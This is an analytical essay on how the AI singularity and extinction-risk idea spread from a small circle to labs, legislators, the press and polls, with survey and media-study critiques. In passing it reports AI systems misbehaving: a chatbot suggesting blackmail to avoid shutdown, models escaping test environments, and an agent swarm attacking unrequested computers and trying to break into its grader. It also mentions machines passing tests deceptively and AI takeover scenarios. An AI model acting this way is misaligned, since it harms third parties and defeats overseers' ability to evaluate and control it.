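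The essay draws on all three of the schools that Yudkowsky separated in 2007, and they fit together badly. The event horizon is Vinge's image for the point past which nobody can see, yet Altman predicted that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes, and that robots might be working in the physical world by 2027. His "one smooth curve", which looks vertical ahead and flat behind, comes from Kurzweil. The larval loop of self-improvement is Good's idea without the intelligence explosion, since Altman expected living through it to feel "impressive but manageable". His evidence that research was speeding up was also weak, because a chemist who writes code three times as fast does not make discoveries three times as fast.

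The essay was much calmer than Altman's 2015 warning. He still put solving alignment first on his list of things to do, but his example of misaligned AI was the social media feed. In 2005, reviewers could treat Kurzweil as an eccentric inventor with a book to sell. Altman ran a company whose product hundreds of millions of people used every day, so he was much better informed than Kurzweil and had a far larger financial interest in being believed.

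### A bestseller and its reviewers

Three months later Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that companies grow AI systems through training rather than designing them part by part, so nobody can choose what a system will end up wanting. A superintelligence whose goals differed even slightly from ours, they wrote, would use the Earth for its own purposes, and people would not survive. They called for an international treaty to stop the work. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and the actor Stephen Fry endorsed the book, and it became a *New York Times* bestseller.

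Reviewers in the general press disagreed sharply. David Shariatmadari, in the *Guardian*, found the book clear but its conclusions hard to accept. Stephen Marche, in the *New York Times*, disliked its parables and revived the old charge of religion by comparing the book to a Scientology manual. Adam Becker, in *The Atlantic*, thought Yudkowsky and Soares were sincere but wrong.

More probing criticism came from people who already worried about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraception. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, thought the analogy was weak because developers, unlike evolution, can test a system in many situations and change it. The usual reply, which comes from Bostrom, is that a machine clever enough to recognise a test has a reason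 to pass it. Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that the book's argument depends on a sudden leap in ability but hardly defends that assumption, which MIRI used to support with the idea of an intelligence explosion. Scott Alexander liked the case for worry but thought the book's story of how an AI might take over sounded too much like science fiction.

### Who should speak for the cause?

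In 2010, multifoliaterose complained that Yudkowsky's manner was driving able people away from the subject. The complaint returned once he had a mass audience. He wore a steampunk outfit to debate an anonymous "AI lab director" on a podcast for $10,000, and the two ended up shouting at each other. One sympathiser then publicly begged him to stop making appearances, saying that he had no degree to impress strangers and dressed as if he did not want to impress them.

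A larger dispute was whether to build a popular movement at all. In April 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* described a protest outside Anthropic's office that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, some with signs about graphics chips. The commentator Anton Leicht opposed a popular movement because he thought a badly run campaign could lose the field's best assets, which were its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. He also expected any campaign that took up everyone's grievances to drop the issue of extinction, since the demands that draw crowds, such as a halt to new data centres, do not necessarily make good policy.

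Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, replied that Congress would legislate regardless, and that whoever took part would shape the result. John Sherman, a former television producer, wanted to recruit parents and the neighbours of data centres first. "I think we have to take side roads to get to the destination," he told Transformer. Sherman is also an example of what Leicht feared. The Center for AI Safety had hired him to run its public engagement and parted with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. He said he regretted the wording and had meant that people would want to shut the work down.

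On April 10, 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about extinction from AI and posted 34 messages on the server of the protest group PauseAI. PauseAI condemned the attack. One case is not enough to decide between McCoy's side and Leicht's. McCoy's side could argue that politics gives angry people something better to do, while Leicht's could argue that more people would hear the message without the background to judge it.

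### Training people to make videos

Some organisations had already decided to reach the public through popular figures. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley for experienced online creators, required that 60% of the work they made during the programme deal with AI's effects on society, from workplace automation to catastrophe. The fellows included former climate campaigners and a woman who made videos about romance novels. The Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on such work.

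ControlAI, a British campaign group, paid YouTubers because they could reach far more people than its own channel. The channel's videos had received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026 combined, while a single video that the group paid a popular YouTuber to make got 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science programme that got 1.8 million views, though Green told the paper that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

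David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed "doomers" for the attack on Altman's house. But Sacks had just started his own political fund, and Leading the Future, a network of such funds backed by investors and AI executives, had reported raising more than $75 million. The Future of Life Institute's programme, at $100,000 a month, would take over 60 years to spend that much.

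Two other objections are stronger. Merve Hickok, whose nonprofit works on fairness and accountability, told The Inquirer that money on both sides had polarised the field and drawn policymakers away from civil rights, which is a new version of the charge of distraction. The second objection is that a creator who keeps whichever title gets the most views will end up with the most frightening one the evidence permits, and may eventually go beyond the evidence. Drew Spartz made a video about an experiment in which one of Anthropic's chatbots suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down, and it flopped. He then found a detail in the research paper that let him change "blackmail" in the title to "murder", and the video got 10 million views.

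### Jacob Coxon resigns

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. In July more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. The letter got far less attention than what a former colleague wrote two months later.

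On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He added that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He thought they felt this pressure because each expected a competitor to go faster if it stopped.

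Critics soon pointed out that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, as Solender (2026) noted in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, and had not worked on safety. The *Wall Street Journal* had published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted, so he had planned the publicity. But he had denied in advance that the post was a "marketing stunt", and it is hard to see it as one, because he gave up his shares in a company that was about to go public, possibly at a value of $2 trillion.

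Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, publicly agreed. Joe Benton, who led a safety team there before joining the evaluation group METR, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

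Hubinger was giving what people in the field call a p(doom), a personal estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparable. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explained why the estimate alarmed outsiders. Inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something that has never happened. Other people hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance that the next aircraft will end in catastrophe. Their reading is reasonable, because even an uncertain 10% is far too high for an aircraft, and a company that does not know whether its product is safe normally has to find out before selling it. But the figure is not a measurement, because it is not based on any record of past cases.

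### Why this resignation and not the others?

Other researchers had resigned with much the same message. The counts for Leike and Sharma come from Lichtenberg, and the last figure for Coxon comes from *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a programmer's blog (paddo, 2026).

| Who left | When | What the person wrote | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
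| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | The companies are "gambling with our lives" | Over 100 million within days, 169 million by September 13 |

X counts a view each time a post appears on someone's screen, so the 169 million views came from fewer people. Even so, Coxon's post had about 28 times as many views as Leike's. Coxon was also the least senior of the three. Newspapers had listened to Joy, Hawking and Hinton because of who they were, but hardly anybody had heard of Coxon before his post.

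The blogger paddo thinks the replies made the difference, because readers take a resignation as one person's claim but see it as a disclosure when the company's own head of alignment science confirms it and adds a number. This is plausible, and Hubinger replied early enough to have helped the post spread. Readers could also connect the warning with a recent event, the models' escape, whereas they had no such event to connect with Leike's or Sharma's warnings.

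Lichtenberg, writing in *Fortune*, proposed two other explanations. One was anger over data centres. When Leike resigned, hardly anyone outside the industry had an opinion about them. By the first quarter of 2026 local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth roughly $130 billion, and over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to restrict it. Sharma left just as opinion was turning. People whose electricity bills have gone up have a reason to share a post that makes AI companies look reckless, whether or not they believe the part about extinction. If this explanation is right, the post's reach reflects the companies' reputation more than the number of people who expect a superintelligence.

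His other explanation was an "availability cascade", a term that the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced in 1999. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily examples come to mind. When one person voices a fear, others hear of it more often, find it more plausible and repeat it, so it seems better supported even though nobody has learned anything new. Some people also go along because they don't want to look complacent. Kuran and Sunstein called people who start such cascades on purpose "availability entrepreneurs". The term fits both the organisations that train video makers and the opponents who talk of an industrial complex of doomers.

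A large cascade of endorsements can be weak evidence that a claim is true. Suppose a warning is as likely to be true as false, and each person has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. The first two people have evidence that supports the warning, and both endorse it. Given their endorsements, the warning is 84% likely to be true. A third person's evidence points the other way, but after weighing it against the two endorsements he still finds the warning 70% likely to be true, so he endorses it too. Everyone after him does the same, whatever their own evidence. A thousand endorsements then contain no more information than the first two. If the warning is false, there was a 9% chance that the first two people would both be misled.

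Lichtenberg stresses that the example works equally well for a true warning, so calling the episode a cascade is no argument against Coxon. It does help a reader decide which endorsements to count. The millions who shared the post add no evidence. Hubinger, Marks and Benton were not copying the crowd, because they knew what happened inside the company and had formed their opinions before September. Neither were the 1,100 people who had signed the July letter, though the letter asked for pacing, which a signer could support without expecting extinction. But all of them worked in a small field where people read the same papers and talk to one another, so there were fewer independent opinions than signatures.

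Three resignations are too few to tell these explanations apart. The causes may well have worked together, since people who already distrust an industry are quick to pass on a warning about it.

### Lawmakers respond

Dozens of members of the US Congress called for action that week. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who usually opposes regulating technology, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, said he would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He was already convinced, and had visited Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI in February. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted his bill to require a "kill switch". One senior Democrat anonymously told Solender, "I think he's wrong," and added that extreme predictions usually undermine the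 person who makes them.

The congressional leaders were in no hurry. Speaker Mike Johnson scheduled a narrow bill on data centres for the four working days the House had left before the November elections. Leicht had warned that legislators would do something like this, acting on the popular grievance and leaving out the extinction risk. California did more, enacting on September 9 the first state law setting rules for independent auditors of AI products, as Geo News' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules* (2026) reported. Coxon had nothing to do with that law, since a legislature cannot write and pass one in a day.

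The same caution applies to Britain, where a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. On September 8, hours before Coxon posted, Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that both countries had bills to ban superintelligence. The British bill, from Labour MP Alex Sobel, would prohibit developing, deploying or operating such systems. On September 11, in a letter that ControlAI published, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked the prime minister to back the bill. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Coxon's post made these efforts much better known, but the people behind them had started earlier.

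### The head of Anthropic agrees

Altman told his staff that week that OpenAI was open to slowing development. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, wrote that if anyone built superintelligence without better alignment, he expected people to "permanently lose control of it". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then said on television of the man who had just resigned from the company, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

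Amodei (2026) had published a plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the day before. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He called this recursive self-improvement and said it was starting to happen across the industry. Altman had described the same loop as good news fifteen months earlier, but Amodei saw it as a reason to slow down because it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

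His other reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the company Hugging Face, and tried to break into the program that graded their work. The damage was small. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

The plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as its own employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Finally, the democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. He thought the pause that the Future of Life Institute had requested in 2023 would have achieved little, because the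 models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much about the danger from them.

Amodei and Coxon agreed on the danger but not on the remedy. Coxon had written that the companies might have to accept a temporary ban on improving their models. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that competition made the risks worse, but noted that when Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed slowing down, the company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. Karpf did not want the industry to police itself. His argument is a good objection to letting Amodei decide, but a weaker one to Amodei's account of the facts, since a company about to sell shares does not usually volunteer that its product could cause a catastrophe.

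### From "hoax" to task force

Trump said on September 10 that he had no concerns about extinction. On September 14 he wrote that AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and that the people trying to limit the technology were part of a "SICK conspiracy". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported that he also called himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI. He declared, "I am the Hoax Buster," which became the headline of Basu's (2026) Axios article.

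More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the broadcaster MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, which Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) called a rare break with the president. Five days later, Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported that other Republicans thought the warnings were a way for the companies to make money, a suspicion that critics on the left had voiced in 2023.

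On October 4, less than three weeks after the "hoax" post, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He had met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The task force would consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as the companies. But its stated purpose was to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI, as ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quoted him. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Later that month he told foreign leaders that he opposed "any form of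 robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

Trump thus adopted the word "superintelligence" without the belief that had gone with it. Good and Bostrom used it to mean a machine that people might fail to control. In the task force's name, it means something for the United States to get first, and a government can pursue that goal without expecting an intelligence explosion.

Chinese officials came closer to the belief. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay on the problems of global AI governance. It warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk he had seen in so authoritative an outlet. The essay shows what officials may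 now say, but it does not commit any ministry to slowing a laboratory down.

### Burnham's tipping point

The British government went furthest in stating the idea. On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that the world might be approaching the moment when AI could improve itself with little or no human involvement. He named the process as recursive self-improvement and called it "a dangerous tipping point" in a statement the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Two days earlier he had phoned Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to ask how worried they were.

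Besides citing the companies, Burnham read MPs part of a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, which Byrne (2026) reproduced in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. "How far this goes is highly uncertain," it wrote, including whether AI could ever build better AI without people. It also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, as *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported. The letter is better evidence than anything executives have said, because the institute tests the models and does not sell them. It is also more cautious than the prime minister's summary, and leaves open whether the process will run away, the point on which Hanson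 and Yudkowsky disagreed.

Burnham's proposals were more modest than his rhetoric. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) had described a government that wanted to lead on regulation but could not agree how far the rules should go. Burnham now promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". Under it, people would be able to tell when an AI was going wrong and step in, developers would disclose risks and incidents, independent experts would check their work, and governments would keep AI out of the hands of bad actors. He would also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Unlike Sobel's bill, none of these measures would stop a British company from building a superintelligence.

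The latest budget had provided another £500 million, but this covered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils as well as the testing of advanced AI. A week earlier, somebody had attacked the computers of the Department for Work and Pensions, apparently with the help of AI. The bill Burnham promised to pass and the action plan his government was to publish on December 9 both concerned cyber security.

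## What surveys and counts of news coverage show

Speeches by prime ministers and posts with millions of views show that the singularity idea has reached important people, but they don't show how many others share it. Researchers have tried to measure this by studying newspaper coverage and surveying AI scientists and the general public. Most surveys asked about related ideas, such as losing control of AI or human extinction, rather than the singularity itself, and the answers depend a good deal on how the questions are worded.

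### Thirty years of the New York Times

For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They found over 8,000 and paid three online workers to read each one. The workers rated the paragraph's optimism and marked any hopes or concerns it mentioned from a list that included loss of control and a harmful or beneficial singularity.

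Coverage of AI rose steeply from late 2009, and optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. But the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control more than tripled after the 1980s. In the newspaper's own subject keywords, AI was most strongly linked to "science fiction" in the early 1990s, while "doomsday" was among the typical keywords for 2010 to 2015.

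The tripling is based on small numbers, since the workers found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year. Fast and Horvitz also counted a paragraph if just one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express that concern.

A bigger problem is that an article can mention the fear without endorsing it. One of the study's examples is a 2009 article about Horvitz's own AAAI panel, which was sceptical of an intelligence explosion. So the study is good evidence that the *Times* discussed the fear more often, but not that the paper's reporters or readers shared it. Software trained on the newspaper paragraphs found a similar rise in Reddit comments about the fear from 2010 to 2015.

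### Before and after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular free news sites in the United States, Britain and India, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little more than sixfold, although they report a tenfold increase in their abstract. Software labelled 49,120 sentences about AI by the kind of situation their words describe. The verb "warn", for example, describes a warning, with a speaker and a topic. The share of articles with at least one label connected with danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

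That rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average article also mentioned AI more often, 11.8 times after the release compared with 8.8 before. More mentions give an article more chances to include an alarming one. If each mention had stayed equally likely to carry a danger label, the extra mentions could still have raised the share to about 47%. A better measure is danger labels as a share of all labels, which rose from 1.76% to 2.19%.

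Two people also read 400 of the sentences with danger labels. One judged AI itself to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were similar. Much of the increase came from mentions of specific abuses such as email fraud, but mentions of vague threats from AI also roughly doubled. News stories expressed more alarm than before, though much of it had nothing to do with superintelligence.

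### How much of the news was about extinction?

The best estimate comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They gathered English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by news outlets in 27 countries, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise and sort the harms each one described. Of the 16,312 articles that reported any harm, 50.6% covered harms to society such as lost jobs and political manipulation, 32.9% covered legal matters and rights, including privacy and discrimination, and only 7.24% covered existential risk. Present harms received far more coverage in these outlets than extinction did, although critics in 2023 had complained that talk of extinction was drowning them out.

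The share of articles on existential risk was largest in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9%, and smallest in Africa. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it in 9.1% of their articles and left-leaning ones in 6.8%. Such small differences could easily come from sorting errors, because GPT-4o, which sorted the articles, often disagreed with the human coders. Its average score was 0.60 on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. Allaham and colleagues therefore reported only the six categories in which it had found at least 70% of the real cases. They could download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls.

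The same team compared news coverage in six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). The sorting was much more accurate this time, with a score of 0.90, but the categories were less useful for this subject because one combined extinction with ordinary malfunctions. That category held 20% of American articles, but the share that concerned extinction is unknown. Within it, right-leaning American outlets wrote about AI annihilating humankind, while left-leaning ones wrote about chatbots whose safeguards were easy to break, a contrast the paper illustrates with examples but does not count. Right-leaning outlets supplied fewer than 6% of the American articles, and the team could download only 17.5% of the articles it had found.

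### Slowing down or speeding up

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, used the largest collection of texts, with 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and 1.39 million posts by verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. Their software grouped words that appear in similar contexts. In the Twitter group that they labelled "existential risk", the nearest words were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". Twitter users were still using "singularity" years after Bostrom and others had dropped it, and it appeared in similar contexts to words for both the best and the worst outcomes.

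They also interviewed people who work with AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They concluded that people argue about whether engineers design AI or it emerges from data, whether it is a tool or something like a colleague, and whether to slow it down or speed it up. Most of those who discussed the moral question stressed either benefits or risks rather than both. One interviewee said of words like "catastrophic", "I switch off completely".

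Anthis and colleagues suggest that complicated warnings get shortened as they spread, so that "superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" becomes "superintelligence is coming", which excites investors. They cite Sam Altman, who wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been crucial to the decision to start OpenAI. The suggestion is plausible, but the study was exploratory and did not test it. All the texts and interviews were in English, and one researcher coded the interviews.

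### What AI researchers answer

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues have run three large surveys of people who had published at leading AI conferences. The most recent, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, also included authors from a journal.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction | Even chance that machines do every task better | Even chance that every occupation can be automated |
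|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 | 2116 |

The last two columns describe nearly the same event, because an occupation consists of tasks. Yet in 2023 the dates were 69 years apart, depending on whether the question mentioned tasks or occupations. Each date therefore reflects the question's wording as well as the experts' opinion.

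Wording affected the extinction estimates too. In 2022 and 2023, some respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the chance that this would happen *because people could not control the AI*, and their median answer was 10%. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, because it is one way for the first to happen. Its estimate was probably higher because naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

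Low response rates add more uncertainty. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of those who replied in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. If the figure for respondents is 38%, the share among everyone invited could range from about 6%, if no non-respondents would have given that answer, to about 91%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is likely, and the organisers tried not to reveal the subject in advance, which should have reduced bias in who replied. Etzioni's 2016 survey had a higher response rate, 41%, but only 80 replies.

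The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% both in 2016, when hardly any researchers discussed extinction in public, and in 2023, when hundreds signed a statement about it. This fits Dan Hendrycks's view that the signers' fears were not new. But 5% is also a convenient answer for someone who thinks a disaster is unlikely and does not want to rule it out.

The researchers surveyed in 2016, six years before ChatGPT, also rated how likely it was that Good's argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. Half thought it unlikely, 29% thought it likely, and the rest put the chances at about even.

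### The public before 2026

Pollsters took up the subject late. The earliest polls that Fast and Horvitz cite date from 2015 and 2016. In one of them, for the British Science Association, about one in three people thought AI was a threat to humanity. In 2015, Monmouth University asked Americans whether they worried that intelligent machines could one day threaten the existence of the human race, and 44% were at least somewhat worried. In January 2023, 55% were. The second poll came after ChatGPT's release but before the pause letter, so the letter cannot explain the rise.

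The longest yearly series comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which asks Americans how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It rose to 52% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, and stayed between 50% and 52% through June 2026.

By contrast, concern about extinction has grown among liberals but not conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Right-leaning outlets may have written slightly more about extinction up to 2024, but if so, their readers did not become more worried.

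### The polls of 2026

The Coxon episode in September led to a burst of polling. On September 16, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, 38% very and 35% somewhat. This is far above Monmouth's 55%, but the two pollsters asked different questions, so some of the increase may not be real.

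Coxon's post seems to have had little effect on general attitudes. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. In the Bentley University and Gallup survey, which Semafor reported in the summer, nearly 40% thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. The two polls differ partly because Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had improved in the two years before 2026, but that change is hard to see in Pew's figures.

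Several polls asked about speed:

- In Labow (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, the AP-NORC Center reported that 64% of 2,140 adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Majorities of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too fast.
- Quinnipiac asked what AI companies should do. Of those polled, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.
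- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

People can want slower development for reasons that have nothing to do with superintelligence. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported that about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. They also spoke to a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry was a stream of driverless trucks on his motorway.

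Four 2026 polls on different questions about AI each found more Americans negative than positive. In the Pew Research Center survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 53% expected more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 42% expected AI's effect on the country over the next decade to be negative and 17% expected it to be positive. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, most Americans called AI's present effect on society mixed, but 35% called it negative and only 10% positive. Together the polls are stronger evidence than any one alone, because four different questions are unlikely to mislead in the same direction. But they concern AI in general. To track what people expect of machines over time,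 the website Our World in Data (2026) relies on YouGov, which asks twice a year whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. The website notes that few such series exist.

Americans are also unusually pessimistic about AI by international standards. In Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Ipsos interviews people online, and its samples in poorer countries are more urban and educated than the population, so the results may overstate excitement there.

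### Why 73% can be concerned and few bring it up

Asking people whether AI might threaten human survival introduces the idea to those who had not thought about it, and they can easily answer "somewhat concerned" without committing to anything. Eileen Yam, who runs Pew's research on science and society, told 80,000 Hours that AI is not at the front of most people's minds. When Pew offers "not sure" as an answer, up to about a fifth of people choose it on some questions.

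Fewer people express a given concern about AI when they have to call it strong or choose it over other concerns. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned about human survival, but only 38% were very concerned. Asked to choose between two dangers, 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own and 52% about people using AI to do harm. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list, and in the first years after ChatGPT hardly anyone said AI. Someone who can name only one problem will usually pick prices, immigration or the government, even if they also fear for human survival.

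The concern people express when asked about AI and the concern they raise unprompted are both real, but they predict different behaviour. Prompted concern suggests which laws people would accept. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down. Unprompted concern better predicts which issues will decide people's votes or bring them to a protest. This difference helps explain why politicians could ignore a danger that most voters said worried them.

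### Scoring the four senses of "mainstream"

The scores in the table refer to the idea that machines could soon far surpass people and perhaps escape human control. They are judgments, and the polls behind them mostly measure worry, which is only a rough guide to knowledge or belief.

| Sense | About 2005 | About 2015 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely known | Probably not; no polls | Partly; a third of Britons saw a threat when asked | Yes; 55% of Americans worried | Yes; 73% of Americans concerned |
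| Seriously discussed | Only in a small circle | Partly, by some philosophers and AI researchers | Yes, by laboratory heads and many researchers | Yes, and by governments |
| Widely believed | No data | Not by most researchers; no data on the public | Researchers divided; public belief unclear | Unclear; many fear it, but the polls do not show how many expect it |
| Acted upon | By a few private donors | Barely; about $7 million in research grants | Partly; a summit and an executive order | Partly; new official bodies, but no American or British ban on superintelligence |

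## The old objections against the record, and what sceptics argue now

Events have since tested several of the arguments made by critics who dismissed the singularity between 2005 and 2017. The critics were mostly right about brains and medicine, but mostly wrong about how fast AI would improve. Proponents also got many dates wrong. In 1996, Robin Hanson asked whether each advance might be harder than the last. That question is still unresolved, and much of today's scepticism depends on it.

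### Brains, chips and experts

PZ Myers argued in 2010 that nobody could read the design of a brain from the genome. Paul Allen and Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that the brain looked more complicated the more closely scientists studied it. Both arguments have held up. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram alone is also not enough to work out what the connections do.

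But AI improved without engineers copying the brain or first finding out how people think. They built neural networks that resemble the brain only loosely and trained them on enormous amounts of text and images. So Myers was right about Kurzweil's method, but his objection didn't apply to AI in general. Kurzweil can't take much credit for the outcome either, since he had expected engineers to get the software by studying the brain. The objection still applies in full to uploading.

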